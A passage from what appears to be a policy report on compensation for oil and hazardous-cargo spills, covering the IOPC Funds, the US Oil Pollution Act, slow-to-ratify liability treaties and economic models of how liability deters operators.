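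The Spanish criminal courts seemed to offer more compensation. A trial court acquitted the ship's captain of the pollution offence in 2013, but in 2016 Spain's Supreme Court found him reckless and removed the cap on the owner's liability. The courts later set the damages at more than €1.4 billion, about eight times what the treaties had provided. The owner had no other significant assets, so Spain pursued the London Club, which the Spanish courts held liable up to the policy's ceiling of $1 billion.

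The Club refused to pay beyond its treaty share. Its policy covered only damages the owner had already paid, and sent disputes to arbitration in London. The arbitrator sided with the Club in 2013, and the English courts upheld the award. Spain then asked those courts to enforce its own courts' judgment. The EU's Court of Justice gave Spain some support in 2022, but the High Court refused to enforce the judgment in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. After 22 years on the case, Spain had obtained from the Club only the money the treaty already guaranteed.

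In 2000, after the *Erika* spill, governments agreed to raise the 1992 Fund's limit by half, to its present level, but the increase took effect only in November 2003, a year too late to apply to the *Prestige* spill. They also adopted the Supplementary Fund treaty in 2003. At the exchange rate of the time, the Supplementary Fund's maximum would have covered about two-thirds of the sum the Spanish courts later awarded. It would have covered a larger share of the valid claims, because the Spanish total included moral and environmental damage that the Fund doesn't pay.

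### Tankers that nobody stands behind

In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago with more than 4,600 tonnes of fuel oil on board. Satellite images from three days earlier show a tug towing the barge away from Venezuela, with a slick at least 40 km long behind them. The barge had no insurer. Its registration papers were incomplete or false, and investigators think a businessman who claimed to own it did so to mislead them. Angolan authorities later arrested the tug for an unrelated offence, but it escaped in November 2024.

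The victims could still claim from the 1992 Fund, which opened an office in Trinidad, received 357 claims worth $48.5 million and had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars ($6.5 million) by the end of 2025. The Fund also paid claims for the oil spill in Israel, although it never learned which ship was responsible.

The contributors pay for this, because the Fund rarely recovers much from those who should have paid. When the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, the owner and insurer refused to meet their obligations, and the Fund paid about $9 million that it doesn't expect to recover. The insurer of the *Alfa I*, which sank in Greece in 2012, owed the Fund €5.26 million but went into liquidation. By late 2025 the Fund had forced the insurer to find buyers for two buildings, for less than €600,000 in total.

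The Fund may even have to pay for damage caused by a crime. In May 2025 a Greek court convicted three men over the sinking of the *Agia Zoni II*, which polluted the coast near Athens in 2017. One was the managing director of a company that had cleaned up the spill. The verdict was four votes to three, and the men have appealed. Meanwhile the Fund has paid innocent claimants, and the Greek courts have suspended that company's claims.

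These ships were small, and the greater danger comes from the "shadow fleet", the old and poorly insured tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions. IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026), written by the Funds' staff, estimates the fleet at 600 to 1,100 ships and warns that the Funds might have to cover the owner's share after a spill. The treaties do not exempt sanctioned oil.

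### The Oman spill and the war exception

The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker under sanctions, was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India when an explosion disabled it off Yemen on 8 June 2026. It drifted for three weeks and hit rocks in an Omani marine reserve on 30 June. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026), which reproduces much of a Fortune article, reports that the ship's last known owner was a Marshall Islands company dissolved in February. Cameroon, whose flag the ship claimed, had suspended its international registry that month after finding that two fraudulent websites were issuing the flag. Nobody has identified an insurer.

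Oman belongs to the 1992 Fund, so this looked like a much larger *Gulfstream*. But in August the Fund told Reuters that it would not help pay for the clean-up because it considered this an "act of war". Sellers (2026), in *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast*, found that Oman was covering most of the cost itself. One maritime risk specialist estimated that clean-up could cost $200 million to $500 million, so even the full $271 million might not have been enough.

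The Fund's position seems hard to defend on the public evidence. Under the treaty, if a saboteur unconnected with a war blows up a tanker, the owner is not liable but the Fund must still pay. The Fund is exempt only if it proves that the damage resulted from an act of war or hostilities, and nobody has claimed responsibility for this explosion. By late August the Fund had not published a reasoned decision.

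*Two Slicks Appear in Gulf* (Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul, 2026) reported that the spill had not been linked to the war between the United States and Iran. It could still be connected to the war between Russia and Ukraine, since *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (MarineLink, 2026) notes that Ukraine has been attacking ships that carry Russian oil. An attack by either side in that war might qualify. But Oman could also argue that its coast was polluted because no one secured a drifting ship for 22 days, and that the explosion was only part of the cause. Oman has three years to take the Fund to court.

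Salvors had stopped the leak by late October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Caroline Bezengi Oil Leaks Off Oman Have Been Halted* (2026). The commentator Thomas Karat argues in *Nobody's Oil* (2026) that if an unexplained explosion counts as war, then so does every deliberate strike on a tanker in the region. Greenpeace has counted more than 609 possible slicks there since February. Karat is right that the war exception could leave many people unpaid. The Fund would find the exception easier to prove in most of these cases than in Oman's, because the attackers in some of them have announced what they did.

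### The American alternative

The United States helped negotiate higher treaty limits in 1984 but never ratified them, mainly because the treaties would have overridden state laws that imposed greater liability. On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude, little more than half of what the *Prestige* later lost. Congress passed its own law, the Oil Pollution Act, in August 1990.

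The Act resembles the treaties in its basic design. The owner or operator is strictly liable for clean-up and damages up to a cap, and must show that it can pay. For a large double-hulled tanker the cap has been $2,500 per gross ton since 2023, so a 100,000-ton ship would owe up to $250 million, roughly three times the treaty figure. Claimants go to the responsible company first. If it hasn't settled within 90 days, they can sue or claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Congress financed the fund mainly through a tax on oil and initially allowed it to spend up to $1 billion on one spill.

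The American cap is much easier to lose than the treaty cap, which an owner loses only by acting intentionally or recklessly. Under the Act, a company loses the cap if it or its contractor was grossly negligent, contributed to the spill by breaking a federal safety rule, or failed to report the spill or cooperate with the clean-up. Accidents on this scale usually involve a broken safety rule. The Act also lets states impose their own unlimited liability.

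The Act did not apply to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which happened before it was passed. An older law on Alaskan oil limited strict liability to $100 million per spill, but Exxon paid roughly $4 billion. It spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and $900 million to settle the civil claims of the federal and Alaskan governments. It also paid damages to fishers and criminal penalties. In 1994 a jury awarded more than 32,000 fishers and others $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed until 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the sum to $507.5 million. The fishers of Mindoro received much less, but most were paid within three years.

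The Act's largest test came from an offshore well. On 20 April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and BP's well leaked for 87 days. The tanker treaties would not have covered such a spill in any country. The Act capped damages from an offshore well at $75 million on top of clean-up costs, which was less than the treaties would have provided for a large tanker spill. BP announced that it would not rely on the cap. Within two months of the explosion it had agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a trust. The claims office financed by the trust paid about $6 billion to more than 200,000 people and businesses in its first year and a half.

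In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied in any case. In 2016 BP settled with the federal government and five states for about $20 billion, mostly payable over many years. MarineLink's *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026) reports that BP has put $6.1 billion into another trust to cover what it still owes. Louisiana agreed in October 2026 to take its remaining payments as a lump sum of about $350 million.

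| Spill | Oil spilled, tonnes | Main source of money | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 37,000 | Exxon, under older American law | $4 billion |
| *Prestige*, 2002 | 63,000 | Insurer and 1992 Fund | €171.5 million |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | 430,000 | BP, under the Oil Pollution Act and other American laws | More than $65 billion |

The totals aren't strictly comparable, because those for Exxon and BP include fines and the companies' own clean-up spending, while the *Prestige* figure leaves out unreimbursed government spending. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

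A higher cap doesn't explain it either, since the caps that applied to Exxon and BP were low. Both companies were also liable under other laws. BP paid $5.5 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act and $4 billion to resolve criminal charges. More importantly, both had the money to pay and a great deal to lose in the United States. BP had wells, refineries and thousands of employees there, and from late 2012 until early 2014 the government barred it from new federal contracts. The owner of the *Prestige* had only one ship, which had sunk.

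A rich defendant can be made to pay more than the treaty limit under other countries' laws too. Total had chartered the *Erika*, and the treaty's channelling rule normally protects charterers. But in 2012 France's highest court ruled that Total had been reckless in accepting the ship and upheld its liability, with the other defendants, for about €200 million of damages. Spain won a larger judgment against the London Club but could not collect it. Domestic law can produce far more than the treaty limit, but only if the defendant is rich and has assets the court can reach.

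### Why the fund works

Oil spills are common enough to keep a specialised office busy. The Funds have handled more than three new cases a year on average, with a permanent staff of 26 and a manual that sets out what they will pay for. They have also learned from this work how to estimate the losses of people without records, which helped when a spill from one small tanker led to 40,000 claims.

The harm is also fairly easy to trace and measure. Laboratories can usually match oil to a ship's cargo, and fishing bans have start and end dates. Few claimants blame the spill for an illness that might have had another cause, the problem that defeated the claims of about 2,000 people after Three Mile Island.

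Shipowners had been insuring one another through P&I clubs since the nineteenth century, before the treaties existed, and the main group of clubs covers roughly 87 per cent of ocean-going tonnage. The treaties could therefore rely on insurers that already knew the business. The club usually has staff or agents near the accident within days. Where this insurance is missing, as in the shadow fleet, the Fund ends up paying the shipowner's share of compensation as well as its own.

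Collecting the contributions is cheap because a few hundred companies bring in most of the oil and governments already record who they are. At the end of 2025 contributors had paid 98 per cent of what they owed. The Fund also has some leverage over governments. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the Fund withholds compensation from that state's public authorities until they arrive. Sixteen states were in this position, including Russia, where two tankers broke up in a storm in December 2024. Private claimants in these states are unaffected.

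Finally, victims can claim without a government acting for them, even when the oil crosses a border. In June 2024 a dredger hit the tanker *Marine Honour* in Singapore's harbour, and some of the oil drifted to the Malaysian state of Johor. There, 137 fishers sent the claims office a request for about 610,000 ringgit, or roughly $1,000 each, without Malaysia having to decide whether a claim against Singapore was worth the dispute. Fisheries experts visited their villages in December 2025 to assess their losses.

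## Liability treaties that took decades to enter into force

Fishers in Johor could claim compensation because the *Marine Honour* spilled fuel oil. If it had spilled a toxic chemical, no international fund would have covered their losses. Governments adopted a liability treaty for such cargoes in 1996, but it won't enter into force until 29 November 2027, and neither Malaysia nor Singapore had joined it by the end of June 2026.

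A government normally has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, before the treaty binds it. Ratification usually needs parliament's approval, and most treaties take effect only when enough governments have ratified them. Several liability treaties have never taken effect, which is one reason they have produced no claims.

### The hazardous cargo treaty

The treaty on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) covers more than 2,000 cargoes, including acids, fertilisers and liquefied gas. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, modelled it on the oil regime, so the shipowner pays up to a cap and a fund financed by cargo receivers covers damage above that, up to a total of SDR 250 million per accident.

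IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) lists the caps. The owner of a 20,000-ton ship carrying chemicals in bulk would owe up to SDR 37 million, based on 10 million for the first 2,000 tons and 1,500 for each additional ton. Because the treaty covers fires and explosions as well as pollution, it reserves up to two-thirds of the money for deaths and injuries.

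The oil treaties with this design each took less than seven years to enter into force. The HNS treaty took far longer, partly because it is much harder to work out who has received what. Receivers contribute in proportion to their tonnage, so governments have to report how much each company receives. For oil, that means tracking one kind of cargo and a few hundred companies. The 1996 HNS text required governments to count dangerous goods that arrive in packages, which many found too burdensome. For liquefied natural gas, it charged the owner of the cargo, who might be in a country outside the treaty and never pay. Some governments also ratified without reporting any cargo figures, although the treaty could not enter into force until its members received a minimum amount of cargo.

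Governments revised the treaty in 2010 to fix these problems. They stopped counting packaged goods and raised the shipowner's cap for those goods by 15 per cent to compensate. They made the receiver pay for liquefied natural gas unless the owner of the gas agreed to, and they required states to submit cargo figures in order to ratify.

Progress was still slow. In *The HNS Convention*, the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, blames the work of setting up cargo reports. In Dutch ports, for example, a storage company may unload chemicals that belong to someone else. *Explanatory notes to the HNS Convention reporting form* (2025), from the Dutch infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat, has one form for the company that physically receives the cargo and another for the company it acts for.

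The other obstacle was competition between ports. The Dutch government had always made ratification conditional on Antwerp and Hamburg, which compete with Rotterdam, coming under the treaty too. When Dutch MPs asked what would happen if Belgium or Germany didn't ratify at the same time, the government (2023) replied that the three countries had agreed on a common date. Otherwise, Dutch companies might have to pay into the fund while companies in neighbouring countries did not.

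The levies look modest. If the fund had to raise SDR 200 million after an accident and charged all of it to the receivers of ordinary bulk chemicals and similar cargoes, the levy would be about SDR 4 a tonne, based on the 49.5 million tonnes that members received in 2025. A company that received 500,000 tonnes would owe SDR 2 million, and a competitor in a port outside the treaty would owe nothing. But the fund collects money only after an accident that the shipowner's share doesn't cover, and it can spread a large levy over several years.

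The Netherlands could also have ratified in 2023 without immediately paying anything, because the treaty needed twelve members and only eight had joined by that November. The risk was that enough other countries would then join to bring the treaty into force while Belgium and Germany stayed out. France, whose ports also compete with Antwerp, ratified on its own in October 2023.

### Four ratifications in one week

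To enter into force, the revised treaty also needed members that together received at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo a year. The first eight fell far short, receiving 17.5 million tonnes in 2022, according to IMO's *Facilitation Of The Entry Into Force And Harmonized Interpretation* (2024), and 19.2 million in 2023, according to IOPC Funds (2024).

A workshop suggested coordinated ratification in 2014. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands committed to this in 2020, and Sweden later worked with them. All four ratified in April 2026 during an IMO meeting in London. IMO (2026) put their combined cargo at almost 28 million tonnes for 2025, more than the first eight members had received in any reported year. At the end of May, IMO confirmed that members had met both conditions, which started an 18-month countdown to entry into force.

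The treaty's supporters could also build on an existing organisation. The oil funds' secretariat has been preparing the new fund since 2010, and it advised governments on cargo reports. In February 2026 it ran a workshop on these reports for Nordic states, and Finland became the thirteenth member in June. The new fund will share the oil funds' London headquarters and director, according to IOPC Funds' *Date for entry into force of 2010 HNS Convention confirmed* (2026). The secretariat's help probably made ratification easier, but the common date seems to have mattered more. The help had been available for sixteen years, and governments settled on the shared headquarters only in May 2026, after the four had ratified.

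Even after 2027, the HNS treaty will mostly help people in the states that have joined. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast, and jet fuel escaped. Jet fuel is too light for the oil treaties but comes under the HNS treaty. Even if the HNS treaty had been in force, it would not have covered pollution on the English coast, because Britain was not among its thirteen members.

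### How long other treaties took

The table counts the years from adoption or signature to entry into force. For treaties not yet in force, it counts to December 2026.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil: Supplementary Fund Protocol | 2003 | 2005 | 1.8 |
| Oil: 1992 revisions | 1992 | 1996 | 3.5 |
| Oil: Civil Liability Convention | 1969 | 1975 | 5.6 |
| Oil: Fund Convention | 1971 | 1978 | 6.8 |
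| Genetically modified organisms: Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol | 2010 | 2018 | 7.4 |
| Nuclear: Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 1997 | 2015 | 17.6 |
| Nuclear: protocol revising the Paris Convention | 2004 | 2022 | 17.9 |
| Hazardous cargo: HNS Convention | 1996, revised 2010 | November 2027 | 31.6 (17.6 from the revision) |
| Antarctica: liability annex | 2005 | Not in force; 19 of 28 approvals by May 2024 | 21 so far |
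| Industrial accidents on shared rivers and lakes: Kyiv Protocol | 2003 | Not in force; 1 of 16 ratifications | 23 so far |
| Hazardous waste: Basel Protocol | 1999 | Not in force; 12 of 20 ratifications | 27 so far |
| Dangerous activities in general: Lugano Convention | 1993 | Not in force; none of 3 ratifications | 33 so far |

The clearest pattern is that the four oil treaties entered into force quickly. But they amount to one case, because much the same governments joined each time and each treaty built on the one before. The other eight treaties are too few to separate one cause of delay from another. They are also not a random sample. For example, they don't include a treaty on spills of ships' own fuel, which took less than eight years.

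It is more informative to compare liability treaties with the environmental treaties they supplement, because both cover the same subject. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took three years to enter into force and has 189 parties, while its liability protocol still lacks the twenty it needs. The main treaty on genetically modified organisms took under four years, and its liability supplement took more than seven. The Antarctic environmental protocol took about six years, and its liability annex has already taken more than three times as long. The difficulty of the subject explains part of this gap. In Antarctica, governments left liability for a later annex because it was the most difficult question and they couldn't agree on it.

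Treaties without liability rules can also be slow to enter into force. One on scrapping ships safely took sixteen years. It is among the treaties that shipping organisations began campaigning in 2025 for more countries to ratify, according to The Maritime Executive's *ICS Wants More Nations to Ratify IMO Conventions* (2025).

Entry conditions also affect how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The Antarctic annex needs approval from all 28 states that took part in the 2005 meeting. If it had needed only twelve, like the HNS treaty, it would have been in force since 2014. The nuclear Supplementary Compensation treaty needed five states with a large combined reactor capacity. Five had already joined, but their capacity fell short until Japan joined in January 2015 (IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Enters into Force* (2015)).

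Ratifying a treaty together can end delays, but it can also cause them. European Union governments agreed to ratify the 2004 Paris protocol at the same time, so they all had to wait for the slowest and did not ratify until December 2021.

### Who would have to pay

One common explanation is that states stay out when they expect to pay more than they receive. The Basel Protocol fits this well. Ferrada and Caldera (2024), in *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability*, say that the protocol has presumably failed because the states that generate the most hazardous waste did not support it. The list in the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements* supports this. The protocol's twelve members include Ghana, Ethiopia and Yemen, but none of the ten European governments that signed it has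 ratified it.

Governments run most of the research stations in Antarctica, so they would often be the ones paying. Ferrada and Caldera suggest that this made them less generous. An earlier treaty on Antarctic mining, which never took effect, would have made mining companies strictly liable for environmental damage. The 2005 annex makes operators pay only if they fail to respond to an emergency, so an operator that responds owes nothing for any damage that remains. Under these rules, the operator of the *Bahía Paraíso*, a ship that sank there in 1989 and caused severe pollution, would probably have owed nothing because there was an emergency response. Even so, nine governments, including those of the United States, China and Japan, had not approved the annex by May 2024.

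The explanation fits the liability supplement on modified organisms less well. The supplement has 55 parties, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's membership list, *Nagoya*. Brazil, one of the largest growers of modified crops, signed it but never ratified it. The United States and Argentina are also absent, but they never joined the main treaty, so something other than the liability rules may have kept them out.

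The oil funds are the strongest counterexample to the claim that net payers stay out of liability treaties. Japan and several western European countries joined early, even though their companies would pay much of the bill. But tankers passed their long coastlines, so they could suffer spills themselves, whereas a country that exports waste mostly risks paying for damage elsewhere. Being a net payer therefore seems to deter governments mainly when their own people are unlikely to be among the victims.

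### Broad definitions and domestic law

The Lugano Convention would have covered damage from almost any dangerous activity. Governments gave their reasons for not ratifying it in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001), which compiles eleven replies.

Britain objected to a "vague and potentially very wide" definition of environmental damage that included heritage and landscape and set no minimum level of damage. Austria and Spain also found the treaty too broad, and Sweden was uneasy about compensation for harm to the environment itself. But Switzerland thought the definition was correct and that changing it wouldn't solve the treaty's problems. Turkey mainly objected that the treaty gave everyone a right to environmental information, which Turkish law gave only to citizens.

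The replies show that the broad definitions worried governments, but contain much less evidence for the common claim that the definitions also deter insurers. Only Norway gave direct evidence of this, reporting that its insurers had found one article difficult to cover.

The Kyiv Protocol is a rough test of whether a much narrower treaty would attract more parties. It covers only industrial accidents that cause damage across a border through shared rivers and lakes, and it limits liability. Twenty-four governments signed it, but the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists one party, Hungary, so a narrower definition was clearly not enough.

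Many governments preferred other laws to the treaty. Austria, Greece and Spain were waiting for the European Union to decide its own approach, and Britain pointed to its domestic rules on contaminated land, polluted water and industrial accidents. Sweden preferred its compulsory insurance scheme, which covered victims whose claims were too old for the courts, to the treaty's thirty-year limit. The United States had also preferred its own law to the oil treaties.

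This explanation is probably right about why rich states saw little need for a treaty, but it doesn't mean victims lost nothing. The EU's 2004 directive on environmental liability lets public authorities make polluters repair environmental damage, but gives private people no right to compensation. A farmer whose land a foreign factory has poisoned still has to rely on ordinary national law.

### Disasters and low priorities

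Disasters often lead governments to write liability treaties. They negotiated the first oil treaty after the *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, and the Supplementary Fund followed the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills. The nuclear Supplementary Compensation treaty was a response to Chernobyl, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan joins nuclear damage convention* (2015), but it took more than 17 years to enter into force.

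Where the disaster happened seems to matter more. Japan joined the nuclear treaty four years after Fukushima. Hungary, the only party to the Kyiv Protocol, was badly affected in 2000 when cyanide from a Romanian gold mine poisoned the river Tisza. Romania signed the protocol but hasn't ratified it. The pattern is not reliable, since Switzerland never signed the Lugano Convention, although the Sandoz fire happened there seven years before the convention. The Netherlands, at the mouth of the Rhine, signed Lugano but not Kyiv.

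States may sometimes leave a treaty unratified without strongly objecting to it. Croatia told UNECE that the Lugano Convention was little known because its sponsors hadn't promoted it enough. Ferrada and Caldera attribute the slow approval of the Antarctic annex partly to low political priority, along with dissatisfaction with the text and fear of costs. They quote a former head of the Antarctic Treaty's secretariat, who wrote that once delegates go home, Antarctica seems to go "to the bottom of the attention pile".

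By May 2024, ten of the states that had approved the Antarctic annex had passed laws to carry it out. Six of them already applied those laws, even though the annex was not yet in force. The other four, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Germany, had suspended theirs until it takes effect.

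## Whether the prospect of paying makes operators safer

A liability regime that nobody invokes may still be working. If operators take more care because they fear having to pay, there will be fewer accidents and fewer claims. The best evidence for this is that small oil producers in Texas polluted less after the state made them buy financial cover. The evidence on oil tankers is weaker. The owner of a failed nuclear reactor might pay only a small share of the victims' compensation, so owners probably have stronger reasons than liability to avoid an accident.

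### How much care an operator buys

Economists usually analyse the question with a simple model, which Shavell set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An operator spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

An operator that always pays for the full harm H minimises x + p(x)H, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, so it chooses the best level of care. But an operator with assets A, smaller than H, can lose only A, so it minimises x + p(x)A and spends less on care.

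Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm. Without precautions there is a 1-in-100 chance of one each year, and every $7 million or so of annual spending on care halves that chance. With x in millions of dollars, this is p(x) = 0.01e^(−x/10). The operator keeps spending until another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. If L is the payment it expects to make after an accident, also in millions, it spends

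x = 10 ln(L ÷ 1,000)

and nothing at all if L is 1,000 or less. An operator that expects to pay the full $10 billion spends $23 million a year, which cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000.

Two other things can reduce L. Victims may be unable to prove who harmed them, so let q be the chance that a claim succeeds. The law may also set a liability cap, C. The operator then minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A, C)

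| Operator's position | Expected payment after an accident | Care per year | Chance of an accident per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | $10 billion | $23.0 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Claims succeed half the time | $5 billion | $16.1 million | 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| Assets of $2 billion | $2 billion | $6.9 million | 1 in 200 | $50 million |
| Cap of $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.1 million | 1 in 150 | $67 million |
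| Assets of $2 billion, and claims succeed half the time | $1 billion | Nothing | 1 in 100 | $100 million |

The operator with $2 billion saves $16 million a year on care and adds $40 million a year to the expected harm. These figures are invented, but low assets, a low liability cap and a low chance of a successful claim each weaken the incentive to take care in the same way, whatever the numbers. Real operators also have other reasons to be careful, since an accident may destroy their plant and managers may lose their jobs or go to prison.

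A company with little to lose may also take on work it should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

An operator that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may take less care under strict liability than under a negligence rule. Suppose the operator has $4 billion. Under strict liability, it spends $13.9 million a year on care. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing after an accident if it has spent the $23 million a year that a court would consider adequate. If it spent less, its care and expected damages would total at least $23.9 million a year, so it spends the full $23 million. With only $2 billion, it would still spend too little. The regimes for reactors and tankers mostly use strict liability because it makes claims easier for victims, though it weakens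 deterrence of operators that can't pay in full. A negligence rule also requires courts to determine what care is adequate, which is difficult for a technology with little history.

### What insurance does to the incentive

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer can see how careful the operator is. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $10 billion and priced the risk correctly would charge $100 million a year to an operator that took no care and $10 million to one that spent $23 million on safety, so the operator would spend the $23 million.

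An insurer that can't see how careful each operator is has to charge them all the same, so taking care no longer lowers the premium. A fully insured operator then spends nothing on care and has an accident once in a hundred years on average, twice as often as an uninsured operator with $2 billion at stake. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that is legally required to carry $1 billion of cover. It might skip extra safety inspections or staff training without its insurer ever noticing. The premium would still do some good, because a company that had to pay it might decide not to build the plant.

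Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this may exclude some that ought to be allowed to operate (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). A small chemical company might be able to pay for the average harm its plant does each year, but not for the worst accident it could have.

### When higher damages help

If some injurers escape liability, courts can make the others pay more than the harm they caused. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that the chance of escaping liability is ordinarily the only good deterrence reason to award punitive damages. If injurers are held liable half the time, doubling the damages makes the expected payment equal the harm. The general rule is to multiply the harm by 1/q, where q is the probability that an injurer is held liable.

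This works only if the operator can pay the larger sum. If damages were doubled, a company with $2 billion could pay the $1 billion it owed for an accident that did $500 million of harm. For an accident that did $10 billion of harm, it would owe $20 billion instead of $10 billion but would pay $2 billion either way. Higher damages therefore can't restore the incentive when the harm exceeds the operator's assets, although they can help indirectly if the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents.

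American law sets another limit. The Supreme Court has treated about ten times the compensatory damages as a ceiling for punitive damages, so a defendant pays at most about eleven times the harm. That makes up for the chance of escaping liability only if at least one claim in eleven succeeds. Calandrillo (2010) argues that the ceiling makes no economic sense and would award punitive damages wherever an injurer might have escaped liability, even if its conduct was not outrageous. By the same reasoning, the *Exxon Valdez* was a poor case for punitive damages, since nobody could have doubted where the oil came from.

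### Liability and safety rules together

Liability gives an operator a reason to act on what it knows and the regulator doesn't, such as how tired its staff are or which repairs it has put off. But a safety rule works even if the operator is too poor to pay damages or nobody sues.

Shavell combined the two in a numerical example. Each company knows how much harm its own accident would do, between $10,000 and $100,000. The regulator knows only the range, so it has to require the same care from every company. The best single standard is $86.12 of spending on care, which is too much for companies that would do less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest.

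| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Better of the two on its own | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety standard | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining regulation and liability works best, because liability makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can relax it. In the last row, liability adds nothing, since no company spends more than the required $86.12.

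Catastrophic accidents are likely to resemble the last row. If a regulator required the operator with $2 billion in the earlier example to spend $10 million on care, liability would have no added effect, because that operator would spend only $6.9 million without the requirement.

The argument from private knowledge also weakens as accidents become rarer. An operator may know its own plant better than any inspector, but if it has never seen a major accident, it may badly underestimate the chance of one. In an extension of the model, Shavell assumes the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. If the danger is greater than companies think, they take too little care even when they could pay for all the harm.

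Some economists would go further and let safety rules replace liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable damages can deter companies from activities that benefit the public. They propose that companies that comply with the rules pay lower penalties or, in some situations, none. American courts generally don't treat compliance as a complete defence. The proposal seems better suited to wealthy companies doing useful work than to companies that could not pay for the harm, because bankruptcy already limits what a court's mistake can cost those companies.

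### Tanker spills after 1990

Spills from tankers and barges in American waters fell after Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised shipowners' liability and made them prove they could pay. *Ten years after the enactment of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (Kim, 2002) took the fall as a sign of the Act's success but did not control for other changes.

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, estimated the effect of the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 using yearly counts of spills from 1976 to 2004. They allowed for the amount of oil shipped, the number and average size of tankers, and the price of oil. They represented the Act by a variable that switches on in 1991, and included the share of tankers with double hulls as a separate variable. Apart from any effect of double hulls, they found about 63 per cent fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons a year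 after the Act. For all spills above 1,000 gallons, their estimate works out at about 45 per cent fewer.

This probably overstates the effect of the Act, and certainly that of liability. The variable for the Act reflects any lasting change from around 1991, including better inspections, new emergency plans and shipowners' alarm at the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Spills had also been falling before the Act, steeply in the early 1980s. Homan and Steiner estimate that without the Act there would have been 94 spills above 1,000 gallons in 2004, instead of the actual seven. That would have been over 80 per cent more than in 1990, which is hard to believe after years of decline. They extrapolated from a model fitted to only fifteen years of data.

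The Act's best-known safety measure, the requirement for double hulls, reduces the oil lost when a ship runs aground, but it can't explain the early improvement. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), the first compulsory retirements of single-hulled ships came only in 1995. In 1994 just 10 per cent of the world's tankers had double hulls. The council's expert committee credited the fall in spills from 1991 to 1995 partly to the Act's liability rules and partly to shipowners' growing awareness of what a spill could cost them. It also credited inspections by ports, by the companies that hired the ships and by classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. It didn't estimate how much each had contributed.

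Tanker spills have become much less common worldwide, according to GlobalSpec's *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?*, so the American law can't be the whole explanation. The law may have had some influence abroad, because many tankers that visit American ports also trade elsewhere. Liability probably prevented some spills, but these studies can't show how many.

### Oil wells in Texas

Texas provides a better test, because a new rule took effect for similar companies at different times. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it, because an unplugged well may pollute the groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state has to plug the well. In 1991 Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, but those with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. In 2001 the state removed that option.

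Nearly all producers bought the bond from an insurer. The insurer promised to pay the state if the producer left pollution or unplugged wells behind, and could then try to recover the money from the producer. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, and 100 or more with a $250,000 bond. Most paid 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, but insurers could charge more than 10 or 15 per cent if a company had weak finances or a poor safety record. A $25,000 bond cost about $500 a year at 2 per cent and $3,750 at 15 per cent.

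Producers had to comply with the bond requirement when they next renewed their annual licences. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, so the timing during 2002 was close to random. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used this to compare companies that already needed a bond with companies that did not yet.

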